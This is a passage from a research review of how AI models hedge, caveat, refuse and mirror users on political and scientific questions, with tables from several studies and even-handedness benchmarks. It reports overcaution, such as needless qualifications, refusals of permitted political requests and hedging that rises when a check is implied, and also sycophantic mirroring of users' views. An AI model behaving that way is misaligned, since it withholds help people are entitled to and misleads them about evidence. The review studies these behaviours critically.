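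How often a model adds caveats and how fairly it distributes them seem to be largely separate. A simple count does not distinguish a model that qualifies half the essays on each side from one that qualifies every essay on one side and none on the other, since both have a rate of 50%. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), training raised a model's even-handedness from 82% to 98%, while the share of answers that volunteered opposing views rose only from 39% to 43%.

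### Caveats that weaken a supported claim

Suppose good studies show that a small fine raises turnout. The modest-sounding caveat "It is unclear whether fines affect turnout" would then be a worse summary of the evidence than saying plainly that they raise it. The caveat also removes one of the main reasons for compulsory voting, so a reader who accepts it may well reach a different conclusion.

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of caution in academic writing. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise each one to hold up under peer review. Another model then checked whether each original claim survived and looked for *ungrounded qualifications*, which are sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the material the writer had.

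| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words of result analysis | Authors' claims softened | Authors' claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |

The newer GPT models added many more qualifications than the older ones, and only GPT-6 Astra often retracted claims outright. One paper's readability scores confirmed that one journal's summaries simplified the science more than others did, but GPT-6 Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

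The caution depended heavily on the request. When asked only to polish the paragraph, none of the 12 models added more ungrounded qualifications than the originals contained. The models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6 Astra still reached about 80% of the level it reached when asked to satisfy peer review. So the same model can hedge the same claim to different degrees, depending on whether the prompt suggests that someone will check it.

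Extra caution can be justified, because authors exaggerate. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's rewrites. The automated tracker had marked most of these claims as retracted. The students agreed that 28 of the model's changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. They never agreed that the model had retracted a claim the paper supported, but they did agree that it had unnecessarily changed four supported claims in other ways. The added qualifications were less often warranted. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong.

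In this sample, GPT-6 Astra's larger retreats from a claim usually made the text more accurate, while its small qualifications mostly added words. The evidence comes from computer science. Political questions have fewer agreed results to check a caveat against, so an unjustified caveat would be harder to spot.

Liao and colleagues could not tell which part of training causes this behaviour, but they found a possible incentive for it. When they removed only the ungrounded qualifications from some of the rewrites, the average score from two models acting as peer reviewers fell by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale. Some of the fall may reflect lost content, since the trimmed texts were shorter. Still, if the models that grade answers in preference optimisation also give higher scores to texts with these qualifications, training could reward qualifications that readers don't need.

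### Hedging and the quality of reasons

On moral questions, hedging often accompanies weak reasons. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. After each verdict, a judge model identified the type of argument used and asked questions suited to that type, such as how likely the consequences are for an argument from consequences. Two judge models then scored the replies on criteria that included whether the *grounds* gave adequate reason for the conclusion.

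The poorly grounded replies were about as long as the well-grounded ones, with medians of 738 and 767 words. But they used verbs of uncertainty, such as "might", more often, about 13 times per 1,000 words compared with 9. The model also expressed doubt in the first person in 27% of the poorly grounded replies and 19% of the others.

One explanation is that models hedge when they run out of reasons. The scoring may also produce some of the pattern. The judges recorded whether a reply narrowed its claim but not whether the narrowing was justified, so a model could lose marks for sensibly conceding a good objection. The study reports only a correlation, and removing the hedges from a weak argument would not add the reasons it lacks.

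Unlike "might", words of contrast such as "however" were more common in defences that dealt adequately with the questions as a whole, perhaps because answering an objection requires stating it first. Counting the two kinds of words together would therefore mix a sign of engagement with a sign of weakness.

The models contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of cases. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that models tend to qualify a challenged claim instead of switching position.

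A qualification can change an answer's conclusion even when the answer takes the same side, which weakens the apparent support for the framing-only claim. Suppose a model first argues that a doctor should tell a patient the truth and, after some questions, that the doctor should do so unless the news would cause serious distress. A test that recorded only "for" or "against" would find the same position both times, but a doctor whose patient would be seriously distressed would get opposite advice.

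### Refusals in place of answers

Sometimes a model gives a caveat and no answer. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses into four kinds. In a *complete refusal*, the model does not do what the user asked. In a *partial refusal*, it objects but gives some of the answer. The other two are *no refusal*, where it simply answers, and *failure*, where the output is irrelevant or makes no sense.

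Published refusal rates differ partly because researchers define refusal differently. An essay on abortion that sets out both sides and endorses neither would probably not count as a refusal under this scheme, but Timoneda counts it as one.

A complete refusal may come from safety training or from an effort to suppress a political subject, and the text often looks the same. To tell the two apart, Yadav and colleagues wrote 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half based on censored tweets and half on prompts considered sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. They then reduced each prompt to its topics and asked only whether the model could answer questions about them. They reasoned that a harmful request may deserve a refusal, but naming a topic does no harm, so a refusal to this second question indicates censorship.

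| Model | Complete refusals, full prompt | Complete refusals, topic only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 25.8% | 11.8% |

The percentages exclude failures, which matters little for these five models but a great deal for Llama 3.1 8B. It refused 63.1% of the full prompts and 26.7% of the topics, but 87% of its replies to the topics were failures, so the 26.7% covers only the remaining 13%.

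Most refusals disappeared when only the topic remained, so they depended on the request as well as the subject. Of the five models in the table, DeepSeek's kept the largest share of its refusals, nearly half. The researchers call every remaining refusal a form of censorship, which seems too broad, because the name of a violent extremist group alone might trigger a safety refusal. The test can also miss censorship, since a model can agree to answer questions about a massacre and then refuse the first one. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method is now more useful than the reported rates.

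The test covers only open refusal, which Yadav and colleagues call *hard censorship*. In *soft censorship*, the model leaves out facts or rewrites history in an answer that otherwise looks complete, which can change the user's conclusion without any caveat or refusal.

A model that refuses to take a position can still give slanted answers. Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position on abortion in all 900 of its scored answers, but Timoneda found that its replies to strongly liberal users earlier in some of the same conversations leaned towards legal abortion. He added this analysis after designing the main experiment, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that users may already have picked up a verdict from the rest of the conversation when the model declines to give one.

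### What readers take away

A needless caveat could make readers doubt a sound answer if they take caveats seriously, but if they ignore them, a model could add any number without affecting their conclusions. There is little evidence on which happens.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer such as "This is general information, not medical advice." The disclaimer appeared in small or bold type at the end, or as a banner at the top. Participants generally trusted the texts, with an average rating of 3.94 out of 5. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much they felt it had influenced them. A few took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said they had more confidence in the AI because it seemed aware of its limits.

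The influence ratings are hard to interpret, because participants gave an average of 3.12 out of 5 even when the text had no disclaimer. The highest average, for a disclaimer in bold type at the end, was only 3.40. People may not know what influenced them, or may have given a middling score to a question that made no sense. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

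Caveats inside the argument may have more effect than a standard line at the end. In the study of defensive writing, four PhD students read some of GPT-6 Astra's rewrites. They rated the authors' certainty at 4.35 out of 5 when the model had only polished the text and at 3.38 when it had tried to satisfy a reviewer. They found the second kind harder to read but answered every question about the content of both kinds correctly. The qualifications may therefore have made the authors seem less certain without obscuring their claims. However, the two versions also differed in other ways, and four readers are too few to generalise from.

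Neither experiment used political answers. The nearest evidence comes from Aldahoul and colleagues, who had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model and measured their attitudes. Models instructed to argue for one side shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with models without such instructions. When the models conversed in their usual way, the researchers detected no persuasive effect and could rule out any effect large enough to meet their preset threshold for a meaningful one. Caveats may be part of the reason, but the experiment did not vary them separately, and models that aren't instructed to argue for one side also use different arguments.

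## Even-handedness: measuring it and training for it

Researchers test *even-handedness* with pairs of requests that differ only in the side of a dispute they support. An even-handed model answers both requests with equal depth, quality and willingness.

Suppose one user asks a model to argue for requiring voters to show photo ID, and another asks it to argue against the requirement. The first user gets this answer, invented here as an example.

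> Voters should have to show photo ID. Without it, a poll worker cannot check that a person is the voter on the list. People already show ID to board a plane, and a state can give a free ID card to anyone who doesn't have one.

An even answer to the second user makes an equally firm case.

> Voters should not have to show photo ID. Proven cases of one person voting as another are very rare, so the rule solves a small problem. It also turns away citizens without ID, who are more often poor or old.

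An uneven answer might look like this.

> Opponents of photo ID claim that it may keep some people from voting, although estimates vary and many states offer free cards. This is a complex issue, and it is important to consider election security as well.

The second user asked for an argument and got a hesitant summary that includes two points for the other side. Nothing in this uneven answer is false, and on its own it might seem careful.

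### Anthropic's paired-prompt evaluation

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies this idea to 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each topic appears in nine types of task, which gives 1,350 pairs. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, questions about the model's opinion and requests to evaluate evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three measures:

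- *even-handedness*, the share of pairs in which both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence
- *opposing perspectives*, the share of answers that acknowledge the other side, for example with a caveat or a sentence beginning "however"
- *refusals*, the share of answers that decline the request

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. The Claude models ran with a system prompt that Anthropic had recently updated to include instructions for balanced treatment of politics, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Some of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may therefore come from those instructions rather than from training.

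Anthropic also trains for even-handedness directly. Its "character training" uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that more closely match a list of written traits, some of which date from early 2024. One trait is to answer in such a way that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. Another is to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without giving its own opinions, and a third is to respect traditional values as well as progressive ones.

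Several of these traits call for taking no position, and a model could satisfy them by being equally vague with everyone. One trait rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", which is hard to reconcile with a test that includes persuasive essays. Anthropic did not compare a model before and after character training, so its scores don't show how much the traits contribute.

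Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories that argue for a political position and requests to persuade the user of one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

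In October, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The automated news site could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that figure in the pages it checked. In its own test of 36 mirrored prompt pairs, a judge from another company passed the two Claude models on 34 to 36 pairs. Even a perfect 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so the test is too small to confirm or refute the 99%.

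The evaluation gives every pair the same weight, regardless of how common the request is. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that politics, policy and social issues account for about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, including those where people follow the news or look up where a candidate stands. A slanted summary probably matters more for these users than a slanted joke, but the two affect the score equally.

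### Models as graders of political bias

A Claude model graded Claude's responses in this evaluation, and some critics object to using any model to grade political bias. A left-leaning grader might not detect when a conservative user gets the weaker essay.

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against two other models. Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness as GPT-5 for 92% of pairs and as Opus 4.1 for 94%. Human raters agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

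High agreement comes easily when most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would still agree on 82% of them:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

The six models' average score was close to 90%, so the 92% agreement is better than chance but less impressive than it looks. Agreement also can't reveal a lean that both graders share.

Disagreements between graders from different companies are more informative. In the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, and its results differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. GPT-5 passed some pairs that Claude failed. In some of these, one answer sounded neutral and helpful but only observed that the issue was complex. In others, both users got real help, but one got a clearer and better-supported argument. The uneven answer on photo ID could therefore pass with GPT-5 and fail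 with Claude.

Claude and GPT-5 also graded by different methods, so Anthropic could not set exactly the same pass mark for both. Claude's grades came from the probability it assigned to each verdict, while GPT-5's came from the verdict it wrote.

The two graders seem to have differed over how similar two answers must be to count as even-handed, rather than over politics, so Llama 4's low score depends partly on a strict reading of the term. This doesn't show whether either grader favours a party. Researchers could test that by taking evenly matched pairs of answers, weakening the conservative answer in half of them and the progressive answer in the rest, and checking whether the grader detects both kinds of change equally often.

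### Political Consistency Training

A model can be equally willing to write two essays, and make them equally long, but still slant them through its wording. Long Phan, Devin Kim and colleagues call this *covert political bias*. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, they sort 38 techniques for it into seven categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Information selection | Presenting one side's most extreme members as typical |
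| Framing and emphasis | Writing "death tax" where the other side would write "inheritance tax" |
| Linguistic manipulation | One side "notes" things while the other "claims" them |
| Agency and causality | "Mistakes were made" for an ally, but a named culprit for an opponent |
| Sourcing and authority | A "respected analyst" against a "partisan blogger" |
| Rhetorical deflection | Answering a criticism by pointing to the critic's own faults |
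| Epistemic double standards | Demanding strong proof from one side only |

In their main example, GPT-5.5 received the same hostile request about Christianity and about Islam. It wrote a long critique of Christianity, with a numbered list of harms that it blamed on the religion's institutions and teachings. It declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered a shorter critique, mostly of particular laws and extremist movements.

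To measure such differences, Phan and colleagues chose 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and Planned Parenthood and the NRA. In separate requests, they asked models to describe each subject as good, bad, right and wrong. They worded each request five ways, which made 1,000 pairs of requests.

For *sentiment consistency*, a judge model checks both answers together for techniques used on one side only, then rates the pair as having no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For *helpfulness consistency*, it rates each answer separately as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful. Both scores are averages, expressed as percentages.

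The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the metric averages the help a model gives each side and doesn't measure the difference. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets the same score as one that half-helps both. Only a score near 100% guarantees nearly equal help, because a model must help both sides almost fully to get it.

A model can score well on sentiment consistency by being unhelpful, because answers that hedge everything contain little to slant. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, scored 48.6% for sentiment consistency, higher than any later Claude model in the study, but only 24.4% for helpfulness. A model that argues whatever the user wants can score well on helpfulness but poorly on consistency. Phan and colleagues therefore trained for both at once, with about 500 prompts for each.

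The helpfulness prompts have the form "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is", where X is a policy, movement or person from either side. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 5. The reward rises with the score, from −4 for a refusal or extreme hedging to 2 for direct, thoughtful help.

The sentiment prompts have the form "Tell me about X". For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. During training, it placed the model's own answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between them. The reward is

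$$r = b \times h$$

where *b* is 4 at the midpoint, 2 one step away from it and 1 at either end. The factor *h* is 3 for real help, 1 for fence-sitting and 0 for a broken answer. A balanced and helpful answer earns 12 points, a slightly slanted but helpful one earns 6, and a balanced but evasive one earns only 4. The model gains more by saying something useful with a slight slant than by avoiding the subject.

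The method pushes every answer towards one standard, which should make the answers to a matched pair similar, but neither reward compares those answers with each other. The method defines balance as the midpoint between two slants that Gemini wrote. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if one slant is stronger than the other, the trained model will learn a lopsided midpoint.

They applied the method to Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. GPT-5.5, which was not the judge used in training, graded the results. The last three columns of the table use prompts that Anthropic published as its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*.

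| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% | 39% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% | 43% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% | 37% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% | 42% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% | 37% | 1% |
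| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% | 27% | 7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% | 30% | 10% |

A small model outscored every larger one on all the measures of consistency. It had an advantage in the first two columns because it was trained on similar requests, but it was not trained on Anthropic's prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed 90% of Anthropic's pairs but scored below 40% for sentiment consistency. Even a slight difference in wording lowers this score, so most of their answers were not necessarily badly biased. Still, a model can score highly for even-handedness and give slanted answers.

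The trained model also ranked first when Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 or DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge, although its sentiment score fell to 45.2% with DeepSeek. The ranking of the companies' models changed from judge to judge. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each gave itself the highest average of the two scores among six company models, by 0.2 and 2.4 points respectively. Claude and Gemini did not rank themselves first, so the evidence of self-preference is weak.

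A system prompt did not achieve the same result. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's own instructions on even-handedness, its answers became more balanced but less useful. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, while helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

The training also moved the model's positions, although it rewarded only how the model wrote. Phan and colleagues had the model choose between US policy proposals and placed it on a scale where Joe Biden sits at −9.4 and Donald Trump at 9.7. The model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the centre but still on the Democratic side. Another language model simulated the politicians' positions. No control model received the same amount of training on unrelated prompts, so further training of any kind might explain part of the shift.

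A separate test estimated how the model trades off the lives of people with different political labels. Its exchange rate between a moderate and someone with another label differed from one-to-one by an average factor of about 28 before training and about 5 after.

### Equal treatment without more caveats

Consistency training made Qwen3-14B far more even-handed but barely changed how often it mentioned opposing views. This suggests that the improvement didn't depend on adding many more caveats, and the helpfulness reward in fact penalised heavy hedging. A model can remove the difference between two answers by adding a caveat to one, deleting a caveat from the other, or improving the weaker argument and leaving the caveats unchanged.

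Other models' even-handedness scores also didn't closely match how often they mentioned opposing views. DeepSeek V4 Pro and the untrained Qwen model both scored 82% for even-handedness, but DeepSeek mentioned opposing views in 27% of its answers and Qwen in 39%. In Anthropic's 2025 results, Grok 4 and Llama 4 mentioned them in 34% and 31% of answers, but scored 96% and 66% for even-handedness.

Even-handedness may not be entirely separate from mentioning opposing views. Across the seven models in the table with both scores, the more even-handed ones tended to mention opposing views more often, with a correlation of about 0.66. With so few models, that could be chance, or careful training might improve both. Even so, a developer can probably remove many caveats without making the model less fair, as long as they are removed from answers on both sides.

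### Training on labelled slant

Consistency training needs a judge that can recognise balance. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to get balanced answers from a model after training it only on biased ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training answers in four editorial styles: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. The progressive styles gave strong answers to progressive requests and weak answers to conservative ones, and the conservative styles did the reverse. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,150 pairs of requests, putting a label before each request to name the style of the answer. At test time, they used a label that was not in the training data, "UNBIASED", with a one-line description of equal rigour towards both sides.

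The labels are meant to teach the model that slant varies with the label, since without them it can learn only that answers are slanted. The model can then connect each slant to its description and perhaps infer what an unslanted answer would look like.

Harris and colleagues trained one control model on the same answers without labels, and another with randomly shuffled labels to check whether any extra text before the request would help. They trained each version five times and tested it on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs.

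| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Biased answers, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Biased answers, shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Biased answers, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| No extra training | 82.0% | 8.7% |

Correct labels raised even-handedness by 15 points. Shuffled labels produced no gain, so the extra text alone had no effect. With correct labels, the gap in hedging between the two answers of a pair also shrank, from 1.67 to 1.31 points on a five-point scale. But the original model did much better than any version trained on slanted answers. The labels recovered a little under half of the loss from the biased training, so a developer with a reasonably fair model has no reason to use this method. It could be useful where only slanted data exist and their slant is known.

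Harris and colleagues treat their figures as evidence only of the direction of the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, and a closely related model had written the training data, so its grades may have been biased towards a familiar style. The experiment also used only one small model and single questions rather than conversations. The method also carries a risk because the model's slant followed the other labels too, so anyone who controls the label can ask for a strongly partisan answer as easily as an unbiased one.

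### When the evidence is unequal

All these tests reward a model for treating two sides alike, which is the wrong goal if one side has much better evidence. For example, one of the 50 pairs in the consistency training study is veganism and the carnivore diet, and one of the requests is for evidence that each is good. Researchers have studied vegan diets far more than all-meat ones, so a model that presents equally strong evidence for both has to exaggerate one case or hold back part of the other.

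The objection applies more strongly to questions about evidence than to persuasive essays. If a user asks what research supports a claim, an honest answer may be "not much". Anthropic's evaluation includes both kinds of request, and its written criterion for even-handedness includes similar strength of evidence for both sides.

A rough calculation shows how this could affect the highest scores. Suppose that two of Anthropic's nine task types concern evidence, and that the evidence clearly favours one side on 15 of the 150 topics. An honest model would then give unequal answers to 30 of the 1,350 pairs. If the grader applied the criterion literally, that model would score at most 97.8%. To score 99%, a model would have to present the two sides as more equal than they are in at least 16 of those 30 pairs. The real numbers are unknown, but near the top of the scale, a higher score could reflect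 either more fairness or more false balance.

The developers of both methods recognise the problem. Anthropic wants Claude to stay factually accurate and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, which implies that it need not present several where there is one. Phan and colleagues list false balance among their 38 techniques of bias. They argue that their training affects only the contested gap between left and right and does not change consensus positions, but they concede that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus. Their reward is highest at that midpoint, and none of the five scores in their results measures whether a claim is true.

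A better target for factual questions would be equal standards. Let *q* be the strength of the case a model presents for each side and *e* the strength of the evidence that side actually has. Equal treatment requires

$$q_L = q_R$$

while equal standards require

$$q_L - q_R = e_L - e_R$$

A model that applies equal standards to both sides presents equally strong cases for them only when the evidence is balanced. Otherwise, it presents a stronger case for the better-supported side.

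Somebody has to estimate *e*, and a developer or grader with a political lean could use that estimate to excuse almost any slant. The main advantage of equal treatment is that it needs no such estimate, and it works well for essays and for disputes about values. For factual questions, researchers could avoid some of the difficulty by choosing pairs on which experts from both camps already rate the evidence as about equal. They could add pairs on which those experts agree that one side is wrong, and lower the model's score if it treats the two sides as equals.

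## Conclusions that depend on who asks and how

Tests of even-handedness compare a model's responses to requests that support opposing sides. They can miss cases where two people ask the same question but get different conclusions because of something they said earlier, their wording, or the language they used.

### Mirroring and what resembles it

*Mirroring*, which researchers often call sycophancy, means moving an answer towards the view that the user appears to hold. Suppose one user says compulsory voting feels like bullying, another says voting is a civic duty, and both then ask, "Should voting be compulsory?" A model that answers no to the first and yes to the second is mirroring.

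A model can also engage with a user's view without adopting it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. A deferential answer calls the poem excellent, while a receptive answer can acknowledge why the user likes it and still point out its flaws.

Sometimes rewording a question changes what it asks. "Should the state fine people who don't vote?" and "Should everyone take part in elections?" can have different answers, because a person can believe in a duty to vote and still oppose the fine.

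A model may also change its answer because the user has made a good point. If someone shows that a country's fines for not voting fall mainly on people too ill to reach a polling station, the model has a reason to give a less favourable answer about those fines. It should then change its answer just as much when a supporter of compulsory voting presents the same evidence.

Tests for sycophancy often score receptive wording as deference. Isley and colleagues had a model write more receptive versions of comments that told Reddit users they had behaved badly. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher on common indicators of sycophancy, such as validation and a positive tone. In a separate experiment, 200 people rated receptive rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and rewrites of model comments 0.13 points higher.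 Training a model to score low on those indicators could therefore make it ruder but no more independent.

### Misleading cues before and after training

Alignment training seems to cause much of a model's tendency to go along with its user. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on multiple-choice questions. Each question came in a clean version and a version with a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact that points to C, or a fake earlier turn in which the model chose C. The researchers counted how often a model answered the clean version correctly but chose the cue's answer when the cue was present.

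| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Base as a share of tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 | 152% |

These counts probably exaggerate the gap, because a base model that answers fewer questions correctly without a cue has fewer correct answers that a cue could change. Gupta and colleagues also give rates for OLMo 2. Among the questions it answered correctly without a cue, the base model followed the cue 5.3% of the time, and supervised fine-tuning raised this rate to 57.7%. That is an elevenfold increase, whereas the raw counts for the base and finished models differ by a factor of about 26.

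Qwen is an exception. Its developers used instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. This may explain the result, but nobody has tested whether it does.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the difference inside the models. They averaged the hidden states from the cases where a model followed the cue, and subtracted the average from the cases where it resisted:

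$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{followed}}-\mu_{\text{resisted}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{followed}}-\mu_{\text{resisted}}\rVert}$$

The denominator only sets the length of *d* to 1. In the tuned models, "followed" cases scored higher along this direction than "resisted" ones in 69% to 82% of possible pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Subtracting the direction while the model answered restored 7% to 20% of the correct answers that had been lost. Subtracting a random direction restored fewer than 5%, so *d* has some influence on the answer.

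Most base models follow too few cues for this calculation. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave each base model the same prompts, grouped by whether its tuned version had followed the cue, and checked whether the base model's hidden states separated the two groups. Some separation would appear simply because the tuned model follows cues on harder questions, so they subtracted the separation they found on the clean versions of the prompts. In the four families other than Qwen, only 1 to 9 percentage points of separation remained.

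Training makes the signal an estimated three to five times stronger. The estimate is rough because it uses different baselines, random directions for the tuned models and clean questions for the base models. Training also changes the signal's direction. The base and tuned directions scored only 0.04 to 0.10 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

The clearest trace in the base models came from explicit suggestions such as "I think the answer is C". Gupta and colleagues propose that pretraining enables a model to detect the suggestion and that later training makes it affect the answer. This is plausible, since fine-tuning teaches an assistant to treat whatever the user writes as relevant.

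In OLMo 2, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, though later stages can add to it, as preference training did in OLMo 3.

The questions mostly tested general knowledge, logic and common sense, and the models had to answer with a single letter, without showing their reasoning. Following a cue on a logic question is a mistake, but few contested political questions have an answer key, so a test of political mirroring has to compare the answers that different users get.

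### One question from different users

Timoneda audited six assistants to make that comparison, using 7,500 conversations. A scripted user reveals a view over seven messages, then asks about the topic and presses twice for a direct answer without saying which answer they want. On the main political topics, the user holds one of five positions, ranging from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. Other conversations open with the question and reveal nothing about the user.

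The *mirroring slope* is how many points a model's positions move towards the user's side, on the scale from 0 to 10, for each step in the user's view. It excludes refusals, which are counted separately. A slope of 1 means that the model's positions differ by about four points between users at the two extremes.

| Assistant | Abortion: refusals | Abortion: slope | Catalan independence: refusals | Catalan independence: slope | Climate change: refusals | Climate change: slope |
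|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0% | 1.16 | 0% | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 96% | 0.51 | 0% | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 70% | 0.46 | 0% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 35% | 2.25 | 0% | 0.03 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 75% | 1.25 | 0% | 0.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | – | 100% | – | 16% | 0.20 |

Every assistant that took positions on abortion and Catalan independence mirrored its users' views to some degree, although Claude's result on Catalonia rests on only ten answers. DeepSeek mirrored them most strongly, with answers on independence averaging 1.7 for users who strongly opposed it and 9.8 for users who strongly supported it.

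On climate change, four of the assistants gave sceptics and believers almost identical answers, but Grok's answers differed. On a scale where 10 means that warming is serious and mainly caused by humans, its answers averaged 6.8 for strong sceptics, and it sided with sceptics outright in about a quarter of its answers to them.

Timoneda also asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all six assistants mirrored the user, including those that refused nearly every question on abortion. He concludes that developers chose to make the assistants restrained on politics. The pizza results show that the assistants can mirror users, but not whether developers intended them to treat political questions differently.

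The scripted users give reasons as well as opinions, so a model that changes its answer might be responding to the argument. A strongly conservative user, for example, says that life begins at conception. But that argument appears many times in the training data, so repeating it is little reason for a model's answer to change halfway through a chat.

### How refusals can hide mirroring

Scoring refusals as 5, which made Grok look centrist, can also hide mirroring. On abortion, DeepSeek took a position in 26% of its answers to strongly liberal users, with an average of 8.2. It did so in 16% of its answers to strongly conservative users, with an average of 0.1. Counting each refusal as a 5 gives

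$$0.26 \times 8.2 + 0.74 \times 5 \approx 5.8$$

for the liberal users and

$$0.16 \times 0.1 + 0.84 \times 5 \approx 4.2$$

for the conservative ones. A gap of about eight points shrinks to 1.6, and both averages look moderate. Over all five kinds of user, this scoring cuts DeepSeek's slope from 1.53 to 0.36 and Claude's from 0.30 to 0.02.

The most extreme assumptions about the refused answers could reverse DeepSeek's result, so Timoneda also tried a milder assumption, that changing a user's politics in a given direction never turns an answer into a refusal. Under that assumption, the gap is at least 7.8 points among users who would get an answer either way.

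A model can also take a position with some users and avoid the same question with others. Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in at most 5% of its answers to anyone else. Gemma avoided the climate question in nearly half of its answers to sceptics but told almost everyone else that humans are causing serious warming.

DeepSeek's replies, like Gemma's, took a side before the question came. In Timoneda's exploratory analysis of those earlier replies, its responses to the user's closing statement on abortion averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals.

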